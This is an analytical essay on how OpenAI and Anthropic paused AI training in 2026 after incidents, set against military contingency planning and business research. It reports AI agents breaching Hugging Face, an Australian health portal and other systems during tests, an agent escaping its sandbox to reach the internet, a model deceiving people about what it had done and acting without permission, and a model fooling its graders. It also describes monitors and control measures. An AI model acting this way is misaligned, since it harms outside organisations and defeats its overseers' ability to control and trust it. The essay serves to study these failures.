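|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training after the attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | From 20 July (announced 18 August) | Not named | Only for Astra's hacking ability, not for the attack | New safety and security requirements (largest run restarted 28 August) |
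| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations | From April | July | 23 July | Not named | None in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Testers commit to a list of practices (resumed by 31 August) |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models | 20 September | 20 September | One run stopped 20 September, wider pause announced 25 September | Not named | Yes, a rule of 18 August on alerts | Gap closed and defences tested again (resumed 1 October) |
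| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in or before September | During those tests | Reported 28 September | Not named | Partly, a compulsory alignment test | None for this model |

The column for who decided is the emptiest, although a usable branch needs a named decider.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

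OpenAI acted quickly after the discovery. It stopped its research computers from running advanced models that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and earns rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, 39 days after the discovery. The public learned of the pause on 18 August, 29 days after the discovery.

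The Preparedness Framework's rule about stopping at the Critical level did not help in this case. OpenAI invoked the rule for Astra on 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but Astra had taken no part in the attack. OpenAI had planned for a model that was too good at hacking, but a less capable model first hacked the wrong target during a test. OpenAI's May *Frontier Governance Framework* would not have helped much either, because it mainly covers models that outsiders already use.

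OpenAI already had the means to prevent the attack. After further testing, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped it. But those safeguards did not protect this test, and the company's monitoring did not extend to every research run in which a model used tools. A staff officer who had to list planning assumptions might have written "our test environments are sealed" and then asked how anyone would know if they were not. (This is much easier to see afterwards, of course.)

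Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the pause by writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. In military terms, that commitment is a commander's intent. It gave a purpose that the company acted on, but nobody could have used it in June to tell which event should stop which run.

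During the pause, OpenAI set the condition for restarting its largest training run. On 18 August the company said the run would wait for more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs and tests. On 1 September it said it had restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place. The two statements may describe the same condition, although having protections in place is different from having evidence that a model behaves well.

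The best evidence OpenAI published was a test designed with the attack in mind. It gave models extremely hard tasks and placed decoys nearby that they were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model running without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging about Astra, but the run that OpenAI restarted was for Astra's successors.

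OpenAI says the pause came at great cost and delayed its research. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack alone cost $4 million to $15 million. The continuing cost of monitoring is harder to estimate because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it now monitors.

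### Anthropic's halt to outside testing

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by an outside evaluator. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest tests to April, so Anthropic took about three months to find out, and might have taken longer without OpenAI's disclosure.

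Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models on 23 July, a date its later account leaves out. It also paused its internal cyber evaluations briefly and, for several weeks, the reinforcement learning tasks it considered riskiest. Outside evaluations had resumed by 31 August, so that halt lasted at most 39 days.

In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios presented this as a public split with OpenAI. The companies' actions differed less than their statements, since both stopped some training that summer and continued the rest.

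Anthropic's conditions for restarting were the most precise of the four. It asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to sealing tests off from the internet by default, checking the seal before every evaluation, and telling the model what it may and may not touch. Evaluators would also monitor each run and end it if the model went outside those limits. For training, Anthropic held some tasks until a person could review them and others until it had a better monitor, so an employee could tell whether any given task was allowed to run.

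Anthropic had practised this kind of pause. In February its staff noticed that a model in training was learning to fool its graders, and they went back to a saved copy from three days earlier. That copy may have taken the least effort to prepare of any branch in the record. In April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks, and required staff to certify each repaired task before using it again.

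Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, with strict criteria for when each team could go back. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the move as part of the response to the summer's incidents, but Anthropic dates it to the spring.

This partly supports the adaptation argument. Anthropic had learned to stop work and set conditions without a public branch plan for doing so. But it admits that its spring effort missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". Staff had prepared well where they expected trouble. They also sometimes dismissed a monitor's warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so good indicators alone would not have been enough.

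### The incident of 20 September

Under OpenAI's August rules, if monitoring raised an alert of the highest priority, meaning a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, they were expected to pause the activity. By September OpenAI also had a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its training was safe enough to go ahead. The safety case relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

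On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a reviewer began looking three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The run then continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI had expected it to stop automatically, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). When it did not, staff were confused about whether they should have stopped it, and someone eventually did so by hand.

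If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run should have ended about 48 minutes after the agent got out, but it lasted about two hours and 48 minutes. Almost all of the delay came after a person knew about the problem. The equivalent in the river-crossing example would be a column that stays at the crossroads after the patrol reports the bridge is down, because each officer thinks someone else will give the order to turn. OpenAI later revised its procedures.

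This is the only one of the four cases in which a written trigger and action clearly existed beforehand, and people still hesitated. I think the more natural conclusion is that OpenAI had not practised the rule enough in the month since writing it, though an advocate of thin plans could say that writing the rule down was useless.

OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, five days after the incident, and stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On the same day it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, so the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) linked the pause to that news. But OpenAI's own report links it to the 20 September incident. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards"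 and that it expected to pause again in future.

OpenAI's report set a firmer condition, that the company confirm it had closed the gap and then test its defences again. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it restarted training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* repeats OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which counts from the incident, but only six days passed between the announcement of the wider pause and the restart. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened.

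OpenAI abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run with extra alignment measures, which is close to a sequel in military planning. It claimed only to have found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Earlier in the year, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found separate weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups had not verified the repairs.

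### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release because of what its researchers had found in testing. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as explaining that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when that might be unsafe.

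The model's cancellation is the mildest of the four cases because it involved no attack and no escaped run. Altman called it a normal business decision, since the model would not have been good for users. Companies often cancel disappointing products without a contingency plan. Without a date for the test results, outsiders can't work out how long the decision took.

A written rule may still have influenced OpenAI's decision. In a September post on AI policy, OpenAI said it had introduced an alignment evaluation for Astra that a model must go through before wider use inside the company. If GPT-6.1 Astra faced the same evaluation, OpenAI had a working decision point, with an indicator and an obvious alternative. OpenAI set no condition for releasing the model later and hoped instead to train future models from the same base.

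On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and singled out its tendency to stay within its authorised scope. On 28 September news came that the next version was worse at this. The episode fits Moltke's warning that plans are unreliable after first contact with the enemy, and it casts some doubt on OpenAI's view that lessons from one model carry over to the next. But OpenAI could catch the problem without foreseeing it, just by repeating the test.

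Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond by releasing no new top model until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or another developer caught up. This suggestion includes an end date and an indicator for resuming sooner, while most of the companies' own statements about pausing lack at least one of these.

### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the summer's events show that adaptation works. Neither company needed a forecast to stop. Each acted within days of learning what its models had done, then wrote restart conditions using knowledge that no planner had in June. OpenAI itself drew this lesson from a smaller episode. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, and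 restored limited access. It concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

The other reading is that the companies chose both the trigger for their response and the condition for ending it after the event, while every extra week was costing them money. A company in that position can persuade itself that it has done enough. The lack of a branch also left more work to do after the event. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A branch would have contained a first draft of the list of workloads that could.

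The delays favour the second reading, but only for part of the problem. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack, and Anthropic took about three months to find its own incidents. Separately, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June. OpenAI found out 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September. Mediafax reports that the agent opened some private files but that, according to the Australian authorities, it did not open any individual's personal data. On 20 September, with the new monitoring in place, the alert took 15 minutes.

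Improvisation therefore worked well for ordering a stop but badly for noticing that something needed to be stopped. This is to be expected, because a manager can invent a response on the day, but nobody can go back and install a monitor before the event. The September incident showed that the order can also go wrong if people don't know who should give it.

Several facts, most of them internal to the companies, would show which reading is closer to the truth. One is whether either company had written down, before 11 July, who could halt research and which workloads should go first. If so, these responses were branches, and outsiders have mistaken an unpublished plan for improvisation. Another is when the restart conditions were written and whether anyone softened them during the pause. Evidence that a team was ready to restart, failed the condition and waited would strongly favour adaptation.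 There is some sign of this, because OpenAI still had a significant number of workloads on hold on 18 August and Anthropic still had some on 31 August.

It is also unclear whether the reviewers on 20 September knew about the 30-minute rule. If they knew it and hesitated anyway, the remedy is rehearsal. If they didn't, OpenAI had publicized the rule without making sure the night shift knew it. The next incident will provide better evidence if OpenAI again publishes the time between the alert and the stop.

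### What the companies have since written down

Three days after announcing its September pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to be as rigorous with AI, because new and complicated behaviour appears at each level of capability.

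The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers would track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with set thresholds that block further progress. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and an alert would call a person on duty and automatically pause the run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

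The proposal covers about half of what a decision point needs. It requires someone to choose before a run continues, but doesn't specify how often a run lasting weeks should be reviewed. The alternative to continuing is obvious, but the proposal doesn't specify who makes the choice, and OpenAI was still working on the framework that would turn its guidelines into rules. A safety case is also not enough by itself. The one for the September run correctly identified the two assumptions that mattered, but staff still lost two and a half hours when the first one failed.

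OpenAI went further on 18 November with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These are real decision points, each with a defined time and a responsible body, although the advisory group's review seems optional. However, a training run takes place entirely within the research stage, so the first safety review comes after the part that went wrong in September. During the run, OpenAI relies on its safety case, its monitors and the automatic stop.

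Most of this is in blog posts, which describe current practice but do not amend the Preparedness Framework. SB 53's duty to explain material changes applies to the framework and may not cover a practice described in a post. According to an OpenAI newsletter, the company has also asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Every large developer would then need the indicator that OpenAI lacked in July.

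Anthropic's list for outside testers contains a true branch, since a monitor must end any run that exceeds its declared limits and alert a person. It also applies to Anthropic's own evaluations. But the list is separate from the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose July version predates Anthropic's disclosure of the incidents. Anthropic said in August that it was planning an independent review by METR and would say more in its next Risk Report.

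The latest proposal would put the decision points outside any single company. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws partly on TechCrunch, reported on 1 December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross one. Altman and Brockman cited OpenAI's own pause as a costly choice that it had made without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. (Anthropic, for its part, said that its six-week delay to training new models had nothing to do with any safety incident.)

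OpenAI would base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

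## How military campaigns fared with and without branch plans

OpenAI had a written rule for the incident of 20 September 2026, and its staff still lost two and a half hours. Four decisions in one summer, known mostly from the companies' own accounts, are weak evidence of whether branch plans are worth the effort. Armies have a much longer record, and historians have had decades to read their files, though not all the cases below favour planning.

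### Germany in August 1914

On 1 August 1914, with Germany about to mobilise, Kaiser Wilhelm II came to believe that Britain was offering him a way to fight Russia alone. According to HistoryNet, he called back the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, who was carrying the signed mobilisation order, and told him that they could now "simply march the whole of our army to the east". Moltke answered that it could not be done, because "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised".

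Moltke had taken over the idea of a rapid campaign against France first from his predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen. The scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online explains this idea as a way to avoid a long war on two fronts. The staff had kept a separate plan for deployment against Russia but stopped updating it in April 1913, presumably because they thought France would join any war against Russia. When the Kaiser asked to turn east, the staff had current timetables only for the west.

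In a passage reproduced on the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), the historian Barbara Tuchman describes 11,000 trains scheduled to cross particular stretches of track ten minutes apart. Moltke told the Kaiser that the arrangements had taken a year of work. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer.

Moltke the Elder might not have been able to improvise a new deployment in 1914. He had exempted mobilisation from his maxim that no plan survives first contact with the enemy, and a staff can't redo in an evening what took a year to calculate. This makes 1914 a strong case for writing branch plans in advance when the response consists of thousands of steps that have to fit together.

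Historians dispute whether Moltke was right about the trains. After the war General von Staab, who had run the railway division, took the remark as an insult to his department and wrote a book to refute it. Tuchman, as quoted on the blog Weapons and Warfare, reports that Staab used charts and graphs to show that he could have had four of the seven armies in the east by 15 August, leaving three to defend the west. But a contributor to the same blog who had read the book says that Staab gave no details of the existing eastern plan, argued at a theoretical level, and was mostly concerned to clear the railway staff of blame for the attack on France.

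If Staab was right, his officers could have improvised the branch in two weeks, and Moltke's nerve mattered more than the missing plan. Tuchman leans toward this view, though a sceptic could say that nobody has shown it was possible. Staab and Moltke both had reputations to protect, and Moltke's remark comes from his own memoirs.

The 1914 case also shows a risk of having branches. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had not made the offer the Kaiser was responding to; the Kaiser had misread some vague words. With a finished eastern plan, he might have sent most of the army away from the French border while France was still Russia's ally. A prepared branch makes it easier to act on a report, including a wrong one, so whoever is responsible for the branch also needs a way to check the indicator before acting on it. Moltke's rigidity may have saved Germany from a blunder, although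 the plan he was protecting failed the following month.

Maintaining a branch plan also takes work. By Moltke's estimate, the general staff needed about a year for each new timetable, so dropping the eastern one saved a lot of effort. Anthropic's old list of interim measures for when safeguards were late would have taken far less to keep up to date.

### The RANKIN plans

Three decades later the Allies prepared branches for the opposite surprise, that the enemy would give way early. At the Casablanca conference in January 1943, they decided to have their planners prepare for a return to the Continent if Germany weakened or collapsed before the main invasion. The work fell to COSSAC, the invasion planning staff under the British general Frederick Morgan. Its name came from the initials of his title, Chief of Staff to the Supreme Allied Commander. *Outline OVERLORD*, the US Army's official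 history of the planning, describes separate sections in COSSAC's army branch for OVERLORD, the invasion itself; RANKIN, the plan for a collapse; and COCKADE, a set of threats meant to hold German forces in the west.

RANKIN had three cases. Citizendium's *Operation Rankin* describes Case A as a weakening of German strength and morale great enough for British and American forces to land successfully before the planned invasion. Case B covered a German withdrawal from the occupied countries, and Case C covered unconditional surrender.

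Dividing the possibilities this way was good practice, but the planners struggled with the indicators. According to GlobalSecurity's history of the plan, *1944*, it was not at all clear to them what "collapse" meant. Earlier invasion plans had also depended on a collapse, which the officers working on them had defined only as a marked deterioration of German morale. Morale was harder to use as an indicator than a destroyed bridge, because nobody had settled how poor it had to be before the ships sailed.

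The Allies never carried out Case A or Case B, and in June 1944 they landed against an army that still fought hard. The main planning file for Case C, at The National Archives in Kew, runs from October 1943 to May 1944. Later planners developed Case C, first as TALISMAN and then as ECLIPSE, into the plan for taking control of Germany after a surrender. It was therefore used in altered form, after a campaign that its first planners had hoped to avoid.

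The other two RANKIN plans were not a waste. They took some staff officers' time, but only after those officers had finished the outline of OVERLORD. Morgan was alert to the danger of planning for its own sake. He told his officers at their first meeting that "planning staff" had acquired a sinister meaning, because it implied "the production of nothing but paper".

One preparation for a German collapse went beyond written plans. In March 1943 the Royal Air Force set up a composite group headquarters, partly to try out ways of organising air power for the Continent and partly to take command if Germany collapsed and the Allies had to return there before they had prepared in detail. By June it had grown into a recognised tactical air force. The collapse did not come, but the Allies needed the air force anyway. RAND now calls this kind of preparation a "no regret" investment, and an AI developer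 could do something similar by giving its monitoring team the means to stop a training run.

### The supply plan for Normandy

COSSAC's staff, which became the core of the Supreme Allied headquarters in January 1944, had considered the possibility of a German collapse before the landing. But the supply plan for the campaign depended on the Germans continuing to resist once the Allies were ashore. Roland Ruppenthal, the US Army's historian of supply, explains in *Logistics and the Broad-Front Strategy* that planners expected the enemy to make a stand at each major river in France and Belgium. They planned for the armies to reach the Seine about 90 days after the landing (D+90) and pause there for at least a month while engineers and supply troops built up ports and depots.

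The table compares the forecast with what happened, using Ruppenthal's figures from that essay and from his longer account, *The Tyranny of Logistics*.

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the Seine | D+90, then a pause of at least a month | D+79, no pause |
| Liberating Paris | D+135 | D+80 |
| US divisions to supply at D+90 | 12, at the Seine | 16, 150 miles beyond it |
| Brittany ports at D+90 | Nearly 14,000 tons a day | Nothing |
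| Reaching the German border near Aachen | D+330 | About D+100 |

The speed of the advance did the damage, while reaching the Seine 11 days early did little harm because the supply system had enough slack for that. On D+49 the Americans were still at the line they should have reached on D+20. In the next 30 days they covered ground that the planners had allotted 70 days, and in the 19 days from 25 August to 12 September the armies covered ground that the planners had allotted 260 days. Repair crews could not extend the railways and pipelines anywhere near that fast, so trucks had to carry nearly everything from Cherbourg and the beaches, along supply lines that eventually reached 450 miles.

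By the second week of September the First Army was getting 3,300 tons a day and the Third Army 2,500, about half of what they needed. The Americans had immobilised three newly arrived divisions to use their trucks. Units hijacked supplies and whole truck companies. Many people at the time believed that more petrol would have kept the armies moving, but Ruppenthal points out that their vehicles had also crossed France without proper maintenance and that the front had almost no spare parts. Late in September, Eisenhower halted the offensive along a large part of the line. Supply dominated the Allies' choices for almost three months.

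A branch plan for a fast advance, studied in the spring, might have led someone to find more trucks and drivers. In early June, the planners noted that an unexpected acceleration would put extra strain on ports and transport, and they had already predicted a shortage of trucks at the slow pace. They had listed their assumption about the pace and understood what would happen if it failed. But the headquarters study on the logistics of a rapid advance beyond the Seine is dated 23 August, the day before the armies closed up to the river, and by then it could only describe the shortage.

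The branch would also have required more resources than RANKIN did. Planners would have had to keep trucks, crews and spare parts in reserve, and set aside shipping space that everyone was competing for, to prepare for a success that few people expected. They might reasonably have decided against it. Their plan had no margin of safety even if everything went to schedule.

The campaign is also the best military evidence for departing from a plan. Ruppenthal writes that it would have been folly to ignore the opportunities that opened in August. The pursuit destroyed most of the German Seventh Army and led to the early capture of the Seine ports and Antwerp. The supply organisation improvised and delivered far more than its planners had thought feasible. Keeping to the plan would have meant stopping at the Seine for a month, giving a beaten enemy time to recover. Eisenhower later told an audience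 to throw the plans out of the window, and he had done something similar in this campaign.

His own choices were partly to blame for this. On 3 August he turned most of the Third Army east instead of sending it into Brittany, whose ports the planners were relying on. He admitted afterwards that he had been willing to delay capturing ports for the sake of bolder moves. One planner at his headquarters saw some poetic justice in the Third Army's later complaints about supplies.

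By September the generals were arguing over whether to risk everything on one thrust into Germany. One proposal would have sent ten or twelve divisions across the Rhine, perhaps as far as Frankfurt, while the other armies halted to free their transport. The planners objected mainly that the idea relied on frightening Germany into immediate surrender. If the Germans refused, the Allies would be on the edge of a supply disaster and would have put off opening Antwerp indefinitely. Eisenhower turned the proposal down. It failed the acceptability test because its worst case was unacceptable and it had no branch plan for that case.

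Another study found that a thrust to Berlin was feasible, provided that by 15 September the main forces had reached the Rhine and Antwerp was unloading 1,500 tons a day. Neither happened in time. The study was wrong, but because its assumptions had dates, anyone could see that within a fortnight. Ruppenthal thinks that people who believe a single thrust could have ended the war in 1944 have neglected supply. They could answer that nobody tried it, and archival research can't settle whether it would have worked.

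The course Eisenhower chose contained a small but complete branch. On 10 September he authorised both American armies to attack, knowing that he could supply them only if they succeeded quickly. General George Patton's superiors instructed him to put the Third Army on the defensive unless he got the bulk of his force across the Moselle within a few days. They wrote this instruction only days before it might apply, when they knew where the armies were and how little petrol they had. A defender of thin plans could fairly cite it as evidence that some branches are better written late.

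### Iraq in 2003

The United States won the invasion of Iraq within weeks but was unprepared for what followed, so Iraq is mainly an example of a missing sequel. American planners started work on the invasion in late 2001 and had an older war plan to build on, but the Pentagon office that was to run reconstruction opened in January 2003, about two months before the invasion.

Years earlier, in June 1999, US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, held a seminar on managing Iraq after Saddam Hussein, according to the Hoover Institution. It briefed a draft plan called Desert Crossing to more than 70 participants from the State Department, the Pentagon, the National Security Council, the CIA and other bodies. General Anthony Zinni, who led Central Command at the time, had noticed that the main war plan covered general security but not political administration,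 basic services or police training. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that obtained the documents, the participants tested a "worst case" and a "most likely" outcome as a kind of feasibility study for part of that plan. They warned that removing Saddam would not by itself make the region stable, and that Washington knew too little about who might replace him.

Accounts differ on what happened to Desert Crossing afterwards. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) quotes Zinni recalling that he rang his old headquarters when an invasion looked likely and told them to dust the plan off. "They said, 'What's that? Never heard of it.'" Air Force General Victor Renuart has said that planners considered the plan's conclusions but rejected them because they called for three armoured divisions, and Central Command preferred one, reinforced by a light infantry division.

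These accounts describe different failures. If Zinni is right, a headquarters lost track of a plan within four years of writing it, and the remedy would be to give each plan an owner and rehearse it. If Renuart is right, the staff knew about the plan but disliked what it would require, and rehearsal would have changed nothing. Someone senior would have had to insist on an answer about what one armoured division would do in the worst case. Both accounts could be partly true, since one office could have forgotten a plan that another had rejected.

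Using Desert Crossing might not have saved the occupation. It assumed 400,000 troops, while the US force in Iraq had peaked at about 160,000 by the time the documents became public in 2006. Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, said in CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems* that, judging by the game, Iraq would have become a failed state even with the larger force. On that reading, the exercise was useful as a warning about the base plan, because planners who cannot write an acceptable sequel to victory have reason to question whether to start the campaign.

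Official and scholarly reviews agree that the planning for postwar Iraq was poor, though they don't blame it for everything. Bensahel's *Mission Not Accomplished* (2006) criticizes a dysfunctional process between government departments, overly optimistic assumptions and "a lack of contingency planning for alternative outcomes". *After Saddam*, a later RAND study by Bensahel, Oliker and colleagues, concluded that the government had failed to challenge its basic assumptions, had coordinated its departments badly, and had not given anyone the responsibility and resources to keep order immediately after the fighting. The developers' policies also failed to name someone responsible and set aside resources.

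The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction, whose office oversaw more than $50 billion of American spending, published a history called *Hard Lessons* (2009). According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, *Hard Lessons* blamed "blinkered and disjointed" prewar planning, but also the insurgency and badly managed contracts. A better plan would have reduced the first problem and perhaps slightly eased the others.

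Before the invasion of Iraq, humanitarian planners prepared for large numbers of refugees, burning oil fields and chemical attacks, none of which happened on the scale they feared. They had no branches for looting, the collapse of the Iraqi state or an insurgency. This may show that the staff should have written more branches, as an advocate of branch planning would argue, but it equally supports a sceptic's argument that the people who choose which branches to write may be the same people whose picture of the future is wrong.

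### Why famous cases mislead

Famous cases make missing branches look disastrous because campaigns tend to become famous when they go badly. An inspector general wrote more than 500 pages about Iraq. Contingency plans that worked smoothly rarely get that much attention, and neither do campaigns that had no contingency plans but whose assumptions all happened to hold. RANKIN is known mainly to specialists, and a reader who wants to see the Case C file has to order a copy.

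Hindsight adds to the bias. Every campaign rests on dozens of assumptions, and when one fails, historians can see which branch was missing, so the omission looks careless. The staff at the time had to plan without knowing which assumptions would fail, and they also lacked branches for many that held. A fair test would need to count both the campaigns in which an important assumption failed and those in which it held, and divide each group by whether the staff had a branch for that assumption. The famous cases are overwhelmingly ones in which the assumption failed and the staff had no branch.

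If a branch takes one unit of resources to prepare and would save 50 if needed, it is worth preparing when the chance of needing it is above 2 per cent. Ruppenthal's figures are unusually good, but even he cannot say how likely a German collapse looked in the spring of 1944, or how many lives and weeks an extra hundred truck companies would have saved. Nobody can do this calculation properly for 1914 or Iraq either.

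The campaigns are good evidence of how the lack of a branch plan causes harm, because historians can trace the effects of the missing timetable and trucks, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Historians also cannot use them to separate the effect of a plan from the effect of the people who wrote it, since a staff careful enough to prepare branch plans is probably careful in other ways.

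### Research on planning in organisations

Business researchers have tried to avoid the first of these problems by comparing many organisations, both successful and unsuccessful, to see whether those that plan more do better. Their main tool is the meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies.

*Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, an early meta-analysis, combined 29 samples covering 2,496 organisations. It reported modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance, along with extensive measurement problems. *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) pooled 87 correlations from 31 studies of public and private organisations and found a moderate positive effect. The largest of the three, *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (Hamann, Halw and Guenther, 2022),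 covered 183 samples, corrected for measurement error, and also found that planning and performance were positively correlated.

If the correlation between planning and performance were a modest 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, planning would account for about 4 per cent of the variation in performance. If both followed a bell curve, about 56 per cent of the firms that planned more than the typical firm would outperform the typical firm, compared with 50 per cent if planning made no difference. That gain is worth having across thousands of firms, but a single firm could easily plan well and do badly.

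The most relevant study for a company facing real uncertainty is Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa's *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?* (2010), which concerns small firms. Planning helped these firms overall, but the benefit varied with the surrounding culture and was smaller for newer firms, which makes sense because they have less experience to plan from. Brinckmann and colleagues recommend planning and learning at the same time, using each to correct the other. OpenAI describes a similar approach of learning from each model, though its critics would say it has done more learning than planning.

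TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023), which announced the study by Hamann and colleagues, argues that planning is still useful in turbulent times, which some managers doubt. It cites the study's finding that the effect of planning has been stable over time and across types of planning. But a steady average over decades doesn't show whether planning helps as much in turbulent industries as in calm ones. The effect also varied with the setting, and manufacturers benefited more than other firms. An AI developer is not much like a manufacturer or a small start-up.

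Not all researchers in the field consider the question settled. *Over Half A Century Of Strategic Planning Performance Research* calls the results of individual studies mixed, inconsistent and counterintuitive. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a profitable firm can afford a planning department and a failing one may have cut it. Some of the samples probably leave out firms that went bankrupt. Famous campaigns are misleading because of the same kind of selection, except that the missing cases are successes.

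George and colleagues found that planning helped most with effectiveness, meaning whether organisations achieved their goals, and they advise against adopting it for efficiency gains. RANKIN would have scored badly on efficiency, as would any branch plan that is never used. An AI developer that judged its contingency planning by what it saved in an ordinary year would probably decide to stop planning for contingencies.

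None of these studies separates organisations that prepared alternatives from those that wrote a single plan and followed it. They measure planning by features such as formal goals, budgets and written strategies, and they mostly measure success as growth or profit. A firm could score highly on all of these measures and still have no alternative ready if its main assumption failed.

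## How much detail a useful branch needs

The researchers in those studies hardly looked at alternatives, so their results don't show how detailed an alternative should be. A developer that writes branches still has to choose how much detail to include, and the most serious complaint against branches is about that choice. Critics could say that a detailed branch is falsely precise, meaning that it includes more detail than the available knowledge justifies.

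### The false precision objection

A sensible critic accepts that planning is useful and that surprises will come, but objects to detailed plans because nobody knows what a model two generations from now will be able to do. Anyone who writes a detailed response to its failures therefore has to make up most of the facts.

Readers may then mistake invented details for knowledge. The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging a detailed story more likely than a plainer version of it. Each added step makes a scenario less likely to happen as written, but tends to make it feel more real. The AI Futures Project writes that in its scenario superintelligence would have arrived "in 2030, to be precise" if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Some readers will remember that date as a forecast, although it is part of a story.

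Detail also directs attention. A company that writes 20 pages about a model escaping from a test will buy monitors for escapes, rehearse escapes and praise the staff who catch them quickly. Meanwhile, the model may be doing harm in a way that the plan covers briefly or not at all. British officials had a similar problem when they prepared carefully for influenza and then faced a coronavirus.

Details also go out of date. Anthropic, for example, dropped its sixfold safety margin for tests after about a year. An outdated branch can be worse than none, because staff in a hurry may follow it without noticing that the team it relies on no longer exists.

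Some AI safety researchers doubt that large, novel projects follow detailed roadmaps. Their examples include the Wright brothers, who flew without anything that today's critics of AI developers would accept as a plan. The usual answer is that the Wrights could crash a glider and build another, but developers may not be able to recover from a failure with the most dangerous AI systems.

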